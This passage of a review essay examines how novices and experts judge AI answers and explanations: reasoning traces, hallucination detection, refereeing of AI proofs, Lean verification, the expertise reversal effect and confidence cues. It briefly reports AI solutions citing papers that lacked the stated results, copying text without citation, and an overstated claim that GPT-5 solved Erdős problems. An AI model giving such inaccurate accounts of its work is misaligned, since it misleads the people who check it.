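In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the trace were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, as people who saw the for-and-against explanation, and both groups were 60.4% accurate. The groups differed mainly in how readily they accepted answers of any kind. Palod and colleagues nonetheless conclude that only the for-and-against explanation made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they call traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative". The summary also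 led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did, though the paper credits only the for-and-against explanation with this.

However, the experiment doesn't establish that traces are informative. The gain in d′ from seeing the trace rather than the answer alone has a standard error of about 0.26, so its 95% range, roughly −0.1 to 0.9, includes zero. That range assumes every judgment is independent, but each person made eight, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

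The next table shows the share of correct judgments by how familiar people said they were with the problem. The numbers in brackets are counts of judgments consistent with the paper's percentages.

| | "I know the answer immediately" | Might solve it with more time | Cannot solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% (35) | 47.4% (97) | 46.7% (60) |
| Full trace | 63.6% (11) | 61.7% (94) | 58.9% (95) |
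| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (24) | 51.8% (83) | 57.0% (93) |
| Explanation for the answer | 76.9% (13) | 61.0% (105) | 51.2% (82) |
| Explanation for and against | 61.5% (13) | 64.0% (89) | 56.7% (90) |

When people didn't know the answer and saw no reasoning, they did no better than guessing. Every kind of reasoning was associated with more correct judgments, and accuracy was 12 to 14 points higher with the full trace. When people did know the answer, those who saw no reasoning did best, but three of the other four groups made only 11 or 13 judgments each in this situation, too few to show that reasoning made them less accurate.

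People in the answer-only group said they knew the answer 35 times, compared with 11 times in the trace group, so the answer-only group had an easier job. With the trace group's mix of familiar and unfamiliar problems, the answer-only group would have scored about 49% instead of 53%. The trace's advantage would then be nearly 12 points instead of 7, a little over twice its standard error if the judgments are independent. This makes it somewhat more likely that the traces helped.

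How they helped is less clear. After each problem, people said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the traces. By our calculation from the paper's percentages, when people found the trace helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones. When they did not, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones. People therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost only when they did not find the trace helpful.

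One possible reason is that these readers called the trace unhelpful because they had found a mistake in it. Another is that they couldn't follow the trace and took that as a sign that the answer was wrong. This inference would have worked reasonably well, because 56% of the answers with traces they found unhelpful were wrong, compared with 45% of the others. But it doesn't involve checking any steps, and it would stop working if wrong answers came with clearer traces.

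The for-and-against explanation gives readers some reasons to doubt an answer, which the mathematicians in the eye-tracking study seemed to look for on their own. Its value probably depends on how often the AI is wrong. Half the answers it accompanied were wrong, so the arguments against an answer supported the correct verdict half the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time, nearly all of those arguments would be against correct answers, and a reader who couldn't judge the arguments might be better off without them.

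### Errors that learners meet while studying

People do much better with material they have studied. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, asked 38 engineering students to judge four solutions by GPT-5.1, each with a short rationale. The problems came from mechanics and from electricity and magnetism, and every student had taken or was taking a course in at least one of these. The students accepted 7.9% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21.1% of the right ones, so they leaned towards rejecting. Their d′ was about 2.2, far above anything in the entrance-exam experiment. (One sentence in the paper's results reverses the pattern in the acceptance and rejection rates.)

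The two experiments are not directly comparable. The engineering questions tested basic concepts, and students who answer a survey about AI errors will be looking for errors. No group saw the answers without the rationales, so the study can't show whether the rationales helped. Students who used AI more often were less accurate (a correlation of −0.36). Heavy use might make people less careful, or weaker students might use AI more.

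Learners who are not looking for errors miss most of them. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 learners had an online textbook and a search engine, and they received a small payment for using a button under every response to report problems. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those who did not. The drop was larger for learners who knew less statistics beforehand.

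Some learners checked a response only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This can work for an expert, because a false claim about statistics will usually conflict with something they know, but a beginner may notice no conflict because they have few beliefs about the subject or mistaken ones. Other learners assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, and people who trusted it less reported its errors more often. The comparison was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and some learners may have noticed errors without reporting them.

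Frequent errors may be easier to spot. In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners working on mathematics problems to get either no feedback or AI feedback that contained errors none, half or all of the time. Learners who knew more beforehand were better at recognising wrong feedback. People whose feedback was always wrong learned more than people who got none. They also spent longer on the task and were more confused, and the researchers suggest that noticing the errors made them think harder. Prior knowledge did not change how much people learned in this experiment, whereas in the statistics study it affected how much the errors hurt.

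### Mathematicians as referees of AI proofs

A wrong argument may still be useful to someone who can repair it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had people from undergraduates to professors use three early models to help prove undergraduate theorems, through a platform called CheckMate. Participants scored each response from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness. The two scores usually rose together, but one GPT-4 response got 2 for correctness, meaning several critical errors, and 4 for helpfulness. It contained the outline of a correct proof and named a theorem that the proof needed. Other responses were entirely correct but too long-winded to help much. The models are long out of date, but the distinction between correctness and helpfulness still matters, because a reader who can't find the critical errors can't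 separate them from the useful outline.

By 2026, AI systems were producing proofs that only a few specialists could check. The First Proof project began in February with ten research problems and no formal grading, and the Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to check. For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the project recruited 30 mathematicians who worked in the fields of the ten new problems. Four AI systems produced 39 solutions of up to 12 pages. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and editors used their reports to place it in one of four categories, from "essentially flawless" to rejection. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system.

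A solution could pass with small errors, so referees had to separate minor errors from major ones. The organisers told them to ask whether a mathematician in the field could certainly fix the error without anyone having to review the correction. To answer that, a referee has to know how hard the error would be to fix, which a novice who spotted the same error would not know.

Referees repeatedly complained that the AI solutions set out routine parts in great detail and hurried over the hardest steps. Some solutions justified a key claim only by appeal to "standard arguments", and some cited papers that did not contain the result. An inexperienced reader who concentrates on formulas will find pages of correct ones and could easily miss the gap in the argument, which takes up a single line of prose. On one problem, several solutions copied phrases, terminology and labels from the problem author's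 earlier paper without citing it, which only a reader who knew that paper would notice. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the lack of citations "egregious".

Even specialists often disagreed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test set from these referee reports by dropping the system whose proofs had the most errors, then keeping only the solutions on which the referees agreed. That left 16 of about 30 solutions, 13 flawed and 3 correct. Some of the disagreement may have been about how serious an error was, not whether it existed. Still, a single expert's approval of a long AI proof is weaker evidence than it sounds.

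In scoring the third round, whose results came out on 14 October 2026, the organisers took account of the time referees lose on bad proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for declining to submit a proof. Submitting a wrong proof could therefore score lower than submitting none, and a system called Siege declined five of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed 9 problems, GPT-6 Astra 7, MerLean 4, Siege 3 and Humanize 0. It warns against combining these results with the second round's, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

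AI now produces more mathematics than refereeing on this scale can check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). At First Proof's ratio of 30 referees to 39 solutions, checking all 722 would take about 555 specialists.

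### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the reader

A computer can do much of this checking if a person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It would reject line 5 of the proof about primes, because nobody can supply a valid reason for a false claim. The reader no longer has to look for missing warrants, and a novice can rely on the result as safely as a professor can. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) reported that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code of this kind.

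A mathematician must still confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes in its coverage of ten results from OpenAI's Astra model. If someone mistakenly translates "if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n" as its converse, Lean will accept a proof of it, because the converse is also true. In the eye-tracking study, 11 of 18 students accepted a written proof with this same fault.

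Reading one statement is far less work than reading 12 pages, but may take just as much expertise. One problem in First Proof's second round concerned an equation with random noise, and what counts as a solution depended on a definition in a 2024 paper. A reader would also have to check the formal version of that definition.

A formal proof also does not show that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE, the model had instead found existing papers that the person who maintains the problem list did not know about.

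Formal proofs can also help people read ordinary ones. Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026), in *Explorable Proofs*, built a tool in which an AI system translates a written proof into Lean and links the two versions line by line. The reader picks a number, and the tool works through each step with it. One of their theorems is that x² − 1 is never prime when x is a whole number greater than 2. If the reader chooses x = 2, which breaks the condition, the tool calculates 3, a prime, and marks the steps that fail. The tool tries an example for the reader, something few students seem to do unprompted.

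Sixteen computer science students studied some proofs with this tool and others as plain text with a chatbot. Their answers to comprehension questions averaged 2.59 out of 3 for correctness with the tool and 1.67 with the chatbot. They were no better with the tool at putting a proof's scrambled steps back in order. All the proofs were correct, so the tool's effect on catching errors is unknown.

Linking a written proof to its Lean version is difficult when the two use different arguments. When Kambhamettu and colleagues tried the tool on a theorem about n² − 1 for odd n, the written proof factored the expression as (n + 1)(n − 1), while the Lean proof replaced n with 2k + 1. Lean confirmed the theorem, but not through the written argument.

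## Why an explanation that helps a novice can burden an expert

The proof tool that Kambhamettu and colleagues built works through each step for students who may not be able to fill the gaps themselves. A mathematician who sees at once why each line follows would need almost none of this help, and research on teaching suggests it could even get in the way. Psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect*, in which guidance that helps beginners can fail to help, or can harm, people who already know the material. Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller reviewed the early evidence in 2003 and explained the effect with *cognitive load theory*, an account of learning based on how little a person can think about at once.

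### Working memory and stored knowledge

*Working memory* holds what a person is currently thinking about and has room for only a few items. Long-term memory has far more room and stores knowledge as *schemas*, organised patterns that a person can call up and handle as one item. For someone who knows Euclid's method, finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is a single familiar routine. Someone who doesn't know the method has to keep track of the two numbers, the remainder, what to divide by what, and why these steps lead to a common divisor.

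Suppose an AI explains its first step: taking 462 away from 1071 twice leaves 147, and any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide 147. This explanation stands in for the schema the novice lacks. They can stop searching for a reason and use the freed working memory to follow the next step. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* gives the same account of why beginners learn well from worked examples, which are problems with the solution steps written out.

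The expert already has a reason. They have to recognise that "taking away twice" is the division they had in mind and check that the two accounts agree, but they learn nothing new by doing so. In cognitive load theory, this effort is called *extraneous load* because it comes from the presentation rather than the problem. An expert could avoid it by skipping the sentence, so the theory predicts the most harm when the extra text is hard to ignore.

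Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler (2009), in *Expertise reversal effect in using explanatory notes for readers of Shakespearean text*, describe some of the studies behind the theory. In one series, new trade apprentices learned more from diagrams with explanations than from diagrams alone. After intensive training, they did better with the diagrams alone. McNamara and colleagues found that filling the gaps in a biology text made it worse for students who knew more, and suggested that gaps make such students think harder. On that account, the fuller text was worse for them because it required too little thinking rather than too much.

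### Shakespeare with and without notes

Oksa and colleagues tested the effect on real experts. The novices were 20 Year 10 students in Sydney who did not know *Othello*. The experts were 22 actors, directors, teachers and academics who had recently worked with the play. Each participant had seven minutes to read the speech in which Othello prepares to kill Desdemona. Half of each group read Shakespeare's text alone, and half read it with a modern English explanation under every line. Everyone then rated the difficulty of the reading from 1 to 9 and answered ten questions about the speech, some on details and some on the whole.

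| | Difficulty (1–9) | Detail questions (out of 10) | Whole-speech questions (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, text alone | 5.40 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| Students, with notes | 3.70 | 5.50 | 5.40 |
| Experts, text alone | 1.73 | 8.36 | 9.55 |
| Experts, with notes | 6.55 | 6.00 | 4.91 |

The notes raised the students' total score by about 4 points and lowered the experts' by 7. When describing their thoughts, seven of the eleven experts who had notes mentioned comparing the notes with their own understanding. One recalled asking of each line, "is that the interpretation that I would offer?" Seven said the notes interrupted them or broke the flow of their reading, and only one found them helpful.

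However, overload may not be the whole explanation. The experts with notes scored 10.9 out of 22, the same as the students with notes. Yet these experts had averaged over 7 out of 8 on an earlier test of the play, and one knew the speech "probably by heart". They could have answered some of the questions, such as how Othello describes Desdemona's skin, without reading anything, and seven minutes of distraction should not have erased that knowledge. Some of them called the notes frustrating and may have put less effort into the test, or the notes may have kept them from using their own interpretations by giving only one for each line.

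The experts also differed from the students in age, profession and much else. Rey and Buchwald (2011), in *The expertise reversal effect*, avoided this problem by creating the expertise themselves. They took 104 students with no experience of gradient descent, a method for finding the minimum of a function, and gave a randomly chosen group an introduction to it. These students were experts only relative to the others, since they had known the subject for well under a day. Extra text explaining the animations raised the novices' scores and lowered the experts'. Differences in cognitive load explained the reversal better than differences in overall motivation did, although the measure of load partly overlapped with how likely students thought they were to succeed.

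The most recent meta-analysis, *A cornerstone of adaptivity* by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025), covers 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants and 176 effect sizes. Its main results, as reported in Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, are that learners with little prior knowledge averaged 0.505 standard deviations (*d*) higher with more support than with less, while learners with a lot of prior knowledge averaged 0.428 lower. If scores follow a normal curve, the average novice with more support does better than about 69% of novices with less, and the average knowledgeable learner with less support does better than about two thirds of those with more.

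Oksa and colleagues found a loss of close to 3 standard deviations on whole-speech questions, about seven times the average loss for knowledgeable learners. The effect tends to be smaller in language and the humanities, which makes this result even more unusual. The averages are probably a better guide to how much unneeded explanation hurts performance.

### When the explanation may be wrong

Three Shakespeare specialists checked the notes on *Othello* for accuracy before anyone else read them. Students can usually trust the explanations they get, but someone judging an AI's answer has to consider that its explanation may be wrong. Even research on AI explanations sometimes sets this problem aside; *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) assumed that its explanations were accurate and left misleading ones to future work.

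Teachers and evaluators also have different goals. A teacher wants students to remember and apply what they read, while an evaluator has to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In the false proof about primes, the fifth line claims that any number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does too. An AI might add, "For example, 65 leaves remainder 1, and so do its prime factors, 5 and 13." This note is true, and it would help a student understand the claim and do better on a comprehension test. But it would also give them a new reason to believe the claim, and nothing in it would lead them to 9, which refutes it. More detail could therefore improve a novice's understanding without changing their discrimination (d′), and make them more willing to accept the answer.

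Even people with the relevant knowledge don't always use it to find errors. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes experiments in which Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, when it was Noah who took them. People who knew this, and who had been told that some questions might be distorted, still gave answers such as "two" to 52.3% of such questions. When the researchers moved the wrong name to the front of a statement and asked whether it was true or false, people missed 26.5% of the errors. People seem to use more of what they know when they judge a statement than when they answer a question, though the change in word order may also have helped.

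Teachers sometimes use wrong examples on purpose. According to *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025), learners gain more from these when someone explains the error or prompts them to explain it. Nobody tells an evaluator whether there is an error or where it is.

The comparing that distracted the Shakespeare readers is what an expert evaluator ought to do. An expert who checks each line against their own knowledge should catch the false ones, so the most likely harm from redundant detail is lost time. Suppose a mathematician needs two of the notes on the nine-line proof, and the other seven take ten seconds each to read and dismiss. With no deadline, they reach the same verdict 70 seconds later. But if they have only three minutes for the whole proof, they have 70 fewer seconds to think of a counterexample, and their accuracy may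 fall as well. An expert who must judge hundreds of AI answers in a day is closer to the second case.

More detail could also make experts more accurate, a benefit that doesn't arise when the material is true. An answer that skips from the question to the conclusion may leave a false assumption unstated, while a longer account lets an expert see it. Cognitive load theory therefore gives good reason to expect that detail will slow experts down, but not that it will make them worse judges.

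### Few experiments vary both detail and knowledge

In a true crossover, novices would judge whether AI answers are correct more accurately with detailed explanations, and experts would do so with brief ones. To test for this, researchers need novices and experts who each see both kinds of explanation or are randomly assigned to one. Few experiments on AI explanations come close to this design. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 user studies, of which 57 reported how much participants knew about the domain and only 18 included people with different levels of knowledge. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) attributes many of the field's inconsistent results to differences in participants' knowledge, but cites just one study that compared domain experts with crowdworkers. It adds that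 most studies rely on participants' ratings of their own knowledge, which may be inaccurate.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) had experienced tutors and novices make decisions about tutoring with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Written reasoning combined with highlighting brought a modest improvement, while highlighting alone had no significant effect. The paper contrasts how readily tutors and novices followed the AI, not how much detail suited them. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) measured accuracy, reliance and cognitive load among 288 people judging loan applications with several types of explanation. However, it grouped people by how much they enjoy thinking, not by what they knew about loans. Explanations of what would have changed the AI's decision seemed less understandable to participants but reduced their cognitive load,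 so an explanation that people find unclear does not necessarily overload them.

Ford and Keane suggest that some explanations may slow experts down on familiar material, but their experiment did not vary the explanations. Results from medicine are mixed. Language-model explanations helped doctors least in one comparison, while step-by-step explanations helped radiologists most in another.

An explanation also can't overload people who don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the vast majority of participants did not read every explanation in detail, but they still improved from 65.5% correct before seeing the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after. Their knowledge of the domain had no clear effect on how long they took. Oksa and colleagues placed their notes between the lines of the speech so that readers would not skip them, whereas many chatbots show their reasoning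 only when the user clicks a button.

### Overload, distrust or skipping

An expert who gains nothing from a detailed explanation may have struggled with it or may not trust the AI that wrote it. The experienced tutors in *AI Knows Best?* sometimes rejected correct suggestions, which the paper attributes to scepticism or confidence in their own expertise. If distrust is the cause, shortening the explanation won't help. Rey and Buchwald's experiment doesn't show which cause is responsible, because their students had no particular reason to doubt the teaching text.

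Experts may also skip a text they don't distrust, because they have learned what they can ignore. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a picture of a gorilla in a fingerprint and asked people to compare prints. Professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss the large version of the gorilla. Robson and Tangen regard this as a sign of skill, since the picture was largely irrelevant to the comparison.

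Eye tracking can at least show whether experts look at an explanation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, where an AI recommended drug and fluid doses and displayed four explanations at once. The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen 962 times per scenario when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the difference came from looking at the advice itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

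The doctors also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's material as when looking at the patient, chart and monitor (23.7 against 12.0 blinks a minute). People tend to blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors seem to have been reading lightly rather than overloaded. Asking them would not have revealed this, because although they rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

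An explanation can also prompt experts to recheck the evidence. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Half of them could open a card that told them where on the image to look and what to look for. When the AI was wrong, people with the card looked back and forth between its advice and the X-ray 8.5 times, compared with 6.0 for the others, and looked at the image for 5.1 seconds rather than 4.3. They rejected the wrong advice 56.5% of the time, compared with 51.2% for those without the card, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Han and colleagues did not test whether the card's effect depended on training.

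Eye movements alone cannot separate overload from distrust, because a long look may mean that a reader is struggling or that they are suspicious. An experiment could separate them by also varying who the expert believes wrote the explanation and whether the extra detail stays hidden until the expert asks for it. The predictions would be roughly these:

| | Overload | Distrust of the AI | Skilled skipping |
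|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the explanation | Rises with detail | Short or long | Short, however much detail there is |
| Reported effort | Rises with detail | Changes little | Changes little |
| Same text, credited to a trusted colleague | Little change | Expert accepts more answers | Little change |
| Extra detail hidden until requested | Expert is faster, perhaps more accurate | Little change | Little change |

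Measuring discrimination (d′) and acceptance bias (c) would also help distinguish distrust from overload. Distrust should mainly make experts less willing to accept any answer, which raises c, while overload should lower d′ or make experts take longer to maintain it. The researchers could also plant a false statement in the part of the explanation that experts don't need. Experts who skip that part would miss the false statement and still judge the answer correctly.

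## Length, fluency and confident tone as reasons to believe

An expert who skips an explanation can fall back on what they know, but a novice often has only the text to go on. Someone who can't tell whether line 5 of the false proof about primes is true can still see nine orderly lines with no sign of doubt. They may take length as a sign of effort, smooth wording as a sign of truth, a confident tone as a sign of knowledge, and step-by-step form as a sign of mathematical skill. Psychologists call such features *cues*, because a reader can use them to guess at quality without judging the content.

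These habits are sensible among people, because it is hard to write a long, clear and confident explanation of something you don't understand. Lack and colleagues also point to the philosopher Paul Grice's norm of conversation, under which people say only what they believe and have evidence for. A language model can write fluent, confident text for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so the same habits may mislead its readers.

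### Two routes to being persuaded

The psychologists Petty and Cacioppo proposed a dual-process theory of persuasion in which people weigh content when they are both able and motivated to do so, and otherwise rely on cues. In a 1984 experiment, they gave students either three or nine arguments for a new university exam. Students whom the exam would not affect agreed more after reading nine arguments, even weak ones. Among students who expected to take the exam, extra arguments increased agreement only if they were strong.

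That experiment varied motivation, whereas expertise mostly affects ability. The theory predicts that length or tone will sway experts less than novices, as long as the experts care enough to read closely. A tired expert with hundreds of answers to judge might rely on those cues too. To test the prediction, researchers need to change a cue, keep the content the same, and compare people who know different amounts about the subject, but most experiments don't include that comparison.

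### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 179 people in the United States how likely it was that a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions were right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old. The explanations came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and about 9 words, and the shortest explanations gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

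People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person rated a right answer higher than a wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing, so the extra confidence went to right and wrong answers about equally.

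The evidence that adding a short explanation had an effect was much stronger than the evidence that lengthening it did. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports a similar pattern in people's decisions. Participants agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time with no reasoning, 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning. When participants also had information that the AI lacked, the figures were 77.3%, 81.3% and 81.7%. The differences between brief and extensive reasoning could be due to chance. The two studies may be compatible because someone can become slightly more confident in an answer without changing their mind about whether to accept it.

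Neither result shows whether length sways novices more than experts. Steyvers and colleagues did ask participants how well they would do on each topic, and the data did not show that those who expected to get more than half the questions right were better at judging the AI's answers. But participants rated themselves rather than taking a test, and for a typical topic they expected to get only 30% to 45% right, so the sample probably contained few experts. The comparison also looked at how well people judged the answers, not how much the extra words swayed them.

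### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from Theta, a fictional AI that was right half the time. Some answers had a one-paragraph explanation, some had three links to sources, and some had both or neither. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

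| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

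Averaged over answers with and without sources, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 points and of wrong answers by about 7. This is close to what we would expect if explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Sources without an explanation did better, raising acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

But readers can also treat the mere presence of sources as a reason to believe an answer. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, and some wrote that an answer without links seemed suspicious. Theta's links were all real and relevant, but a reader who doesn't click can't tell a real source from an invented one. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which even random citations in AI answers raised trust.

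Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A contradiction is better evidence than length or tone because at least one of the two statements must be false, and a reader can spot the contradiction without knowing anything about Brazil. Even so, people accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so other differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

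Kim and colleagues did not measure expertise, and they picked questions that few people could answer from memory. They suggest that readers who are short of time or knowledge rely on fluency, but all of Theta's explanations were fluent. To test this, researchers would need fluent and clumsy versions of the same explanation.

### Confident wording

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer. This strongly affected people's confidence with all three models. But the instruction also changed the reasons the models gave. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the right answer is their velocity. The unsure version included the objection that the carts might be moving in different directions. A physicist would dismiss this at once, because carts that are stuck together move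 together, but a novice might see it as a real reason for doubt. The experiment therefore mixes the effect of sounding unsure with the effect of giving reasons to be unsure.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the tone of an AI's reasoning by changing only its wording. Each of 800 crowdworkers saw a picture and a short text about a social situation, along with the AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or had one of three flaws, and its wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral, or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). People reported an error in 69.0% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself, 66.3% where it included an invented detail, 39.4% where it left out a necessary premise, and 15.5% where it was sound. The researchers also found that missing premises were the most common flaw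 in the unedited reasoning of six models.

People reported errors 50.4% of the time with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people check less carefully. But these three figures average 46%, close to the 48% average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58% for flawed reasoning, so they seem to include false alarms about sound reasoning. Confident wording may have made people less willing to report any error, real or not, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound.

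Tone had no detectable effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the AI. Those results average over right and wrong verdicts, so they could mask an effect that occurs with only one kind. The study did not compare experts with novices, and it is hard to say who would count as an expert on everyday moral questions.

People who missed a flaw in the AI's reasoning trusted it about as much as people who saw sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 out of 7), while those who reported the flaw rated their trust at 1.99. Finding a flaw may lower trust, but people who already disliked the verdict may also have looked harder for flaws.

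### Step-by-step form and belief in a superior machine

Lack and colleagues think the fourth cue, step-by-step form, leads people to defer if they also believe the AI knows more than they do. To explain why that belief matters, they draw on the philosopher Zagzebski, who describes a trusted authority's view as replacing a person's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. They also cite a study of medical AI in which some participants, when shown explanations that conflicted with known facts, responded that "the model must know something I don't".

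To test this argument, researchers could vary both whether people see the steps and whether they believe the AI outperforms them. If Lack and colleagues are right, the steps should raise acceptance mainly among people who hold that belief. This group might include experts, such as a doctor who has read that AI beats doctors at diagnosis, and leave out some novices, such as a patient who distrusts computers.

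### Experts and non-experts identifying birds

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) varied the tone of an AI's explanations to bird experts and non-experts. They recruited 136 people, partly through birding and conservation groups, and asked them to identify six birds. A statistical procedure sorted them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Participants then saw photographs of 12 more birds. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and explanation, and answered again. The AI was right about six of the 12.

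As explanations, some participants got written descriptions and others got three similar photographs. Half of the explanations fitted the species the AI had named, whether or not the AI was right. A description did not fit if it gave the species a feature it lacks, such as a grey head on a Cerulean Warbler. Photographs did not fit if at least two showed some other species. The wording around each explanation was assertive ("definitely", "clearly"), non-assertive ("might be", "appears to be") or neutral.

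With either kind of explanation, tone had no detectable effect on whether people switched to correct advice (RAIR) or kept their own correct answers (RSR). Expertise had a large effect. The first column below is calculated from the improvements Morrison and colleagues report.

| | First answer right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, descriptions | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts, photographs | 8.3% | 43.0% |
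| Experts, descriptions | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts, photographs | 45.8% | 55.4% |

Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 50%. The non-experts came close to doing that, while the experts did better with the AI's advice than they or the AI did alone. Non-experts switched to correct advice more often than experts did, but experts were more likely to keep their own correct answers when the AI was wrong.

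The effect of photographs also depended on whether they fitted the AI's answer. When the AI was right, fitting photographs raised RAIR by 26 points among non-experts and by 16 among experts, though the experts' increase could be due to chance. This agrees with the prediction that explanations sway novices more. When the AI was wrong, however, experts kept 57% of their right answers if the photographs did not fit the AI's answer, and only 29% if they did. Many experts seem to have abandoned a correct identification because they saw three photographs that matched the AI's wrong answer. Written descriptions had no such effect.

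Morrison and colleagues suggest that the experts were reacting to how consistent the photographs looked, which would mean that a cue misled them. But some of the photographs that did not fit the AI's answer showed the right bird. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee Warbler an Orange-crowned Warbler but showed three photographs of Tennessee Warblers. An expert who had recognised the bird would rightly have taken those photographs as support for their own identification, so part of the gap may come from experts judging the photographs' content well.

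The non-experts' RSR did not differ detectably between fitting and ill-fitting explanations, but the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference. The 53 non-experts gave only about 46 correct first answers in total, and RSR is calculated only from those where the AI was wrong. The analysis also did not test whether tone affected experts and non-experts differently. Morrison and colleagues describe another experiment, from which Calisto and colleagues concluded that the best tone for radiologists depends on their experience.

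These experiments show that novices accept AI advice more often. Novices might do so even if they ignored the explanation, because they have less knowledge of their own to check the advice against. The experiments therefore don't show that novices are always more swayed by surface features, though people often assume this.

### When a cue is worth following

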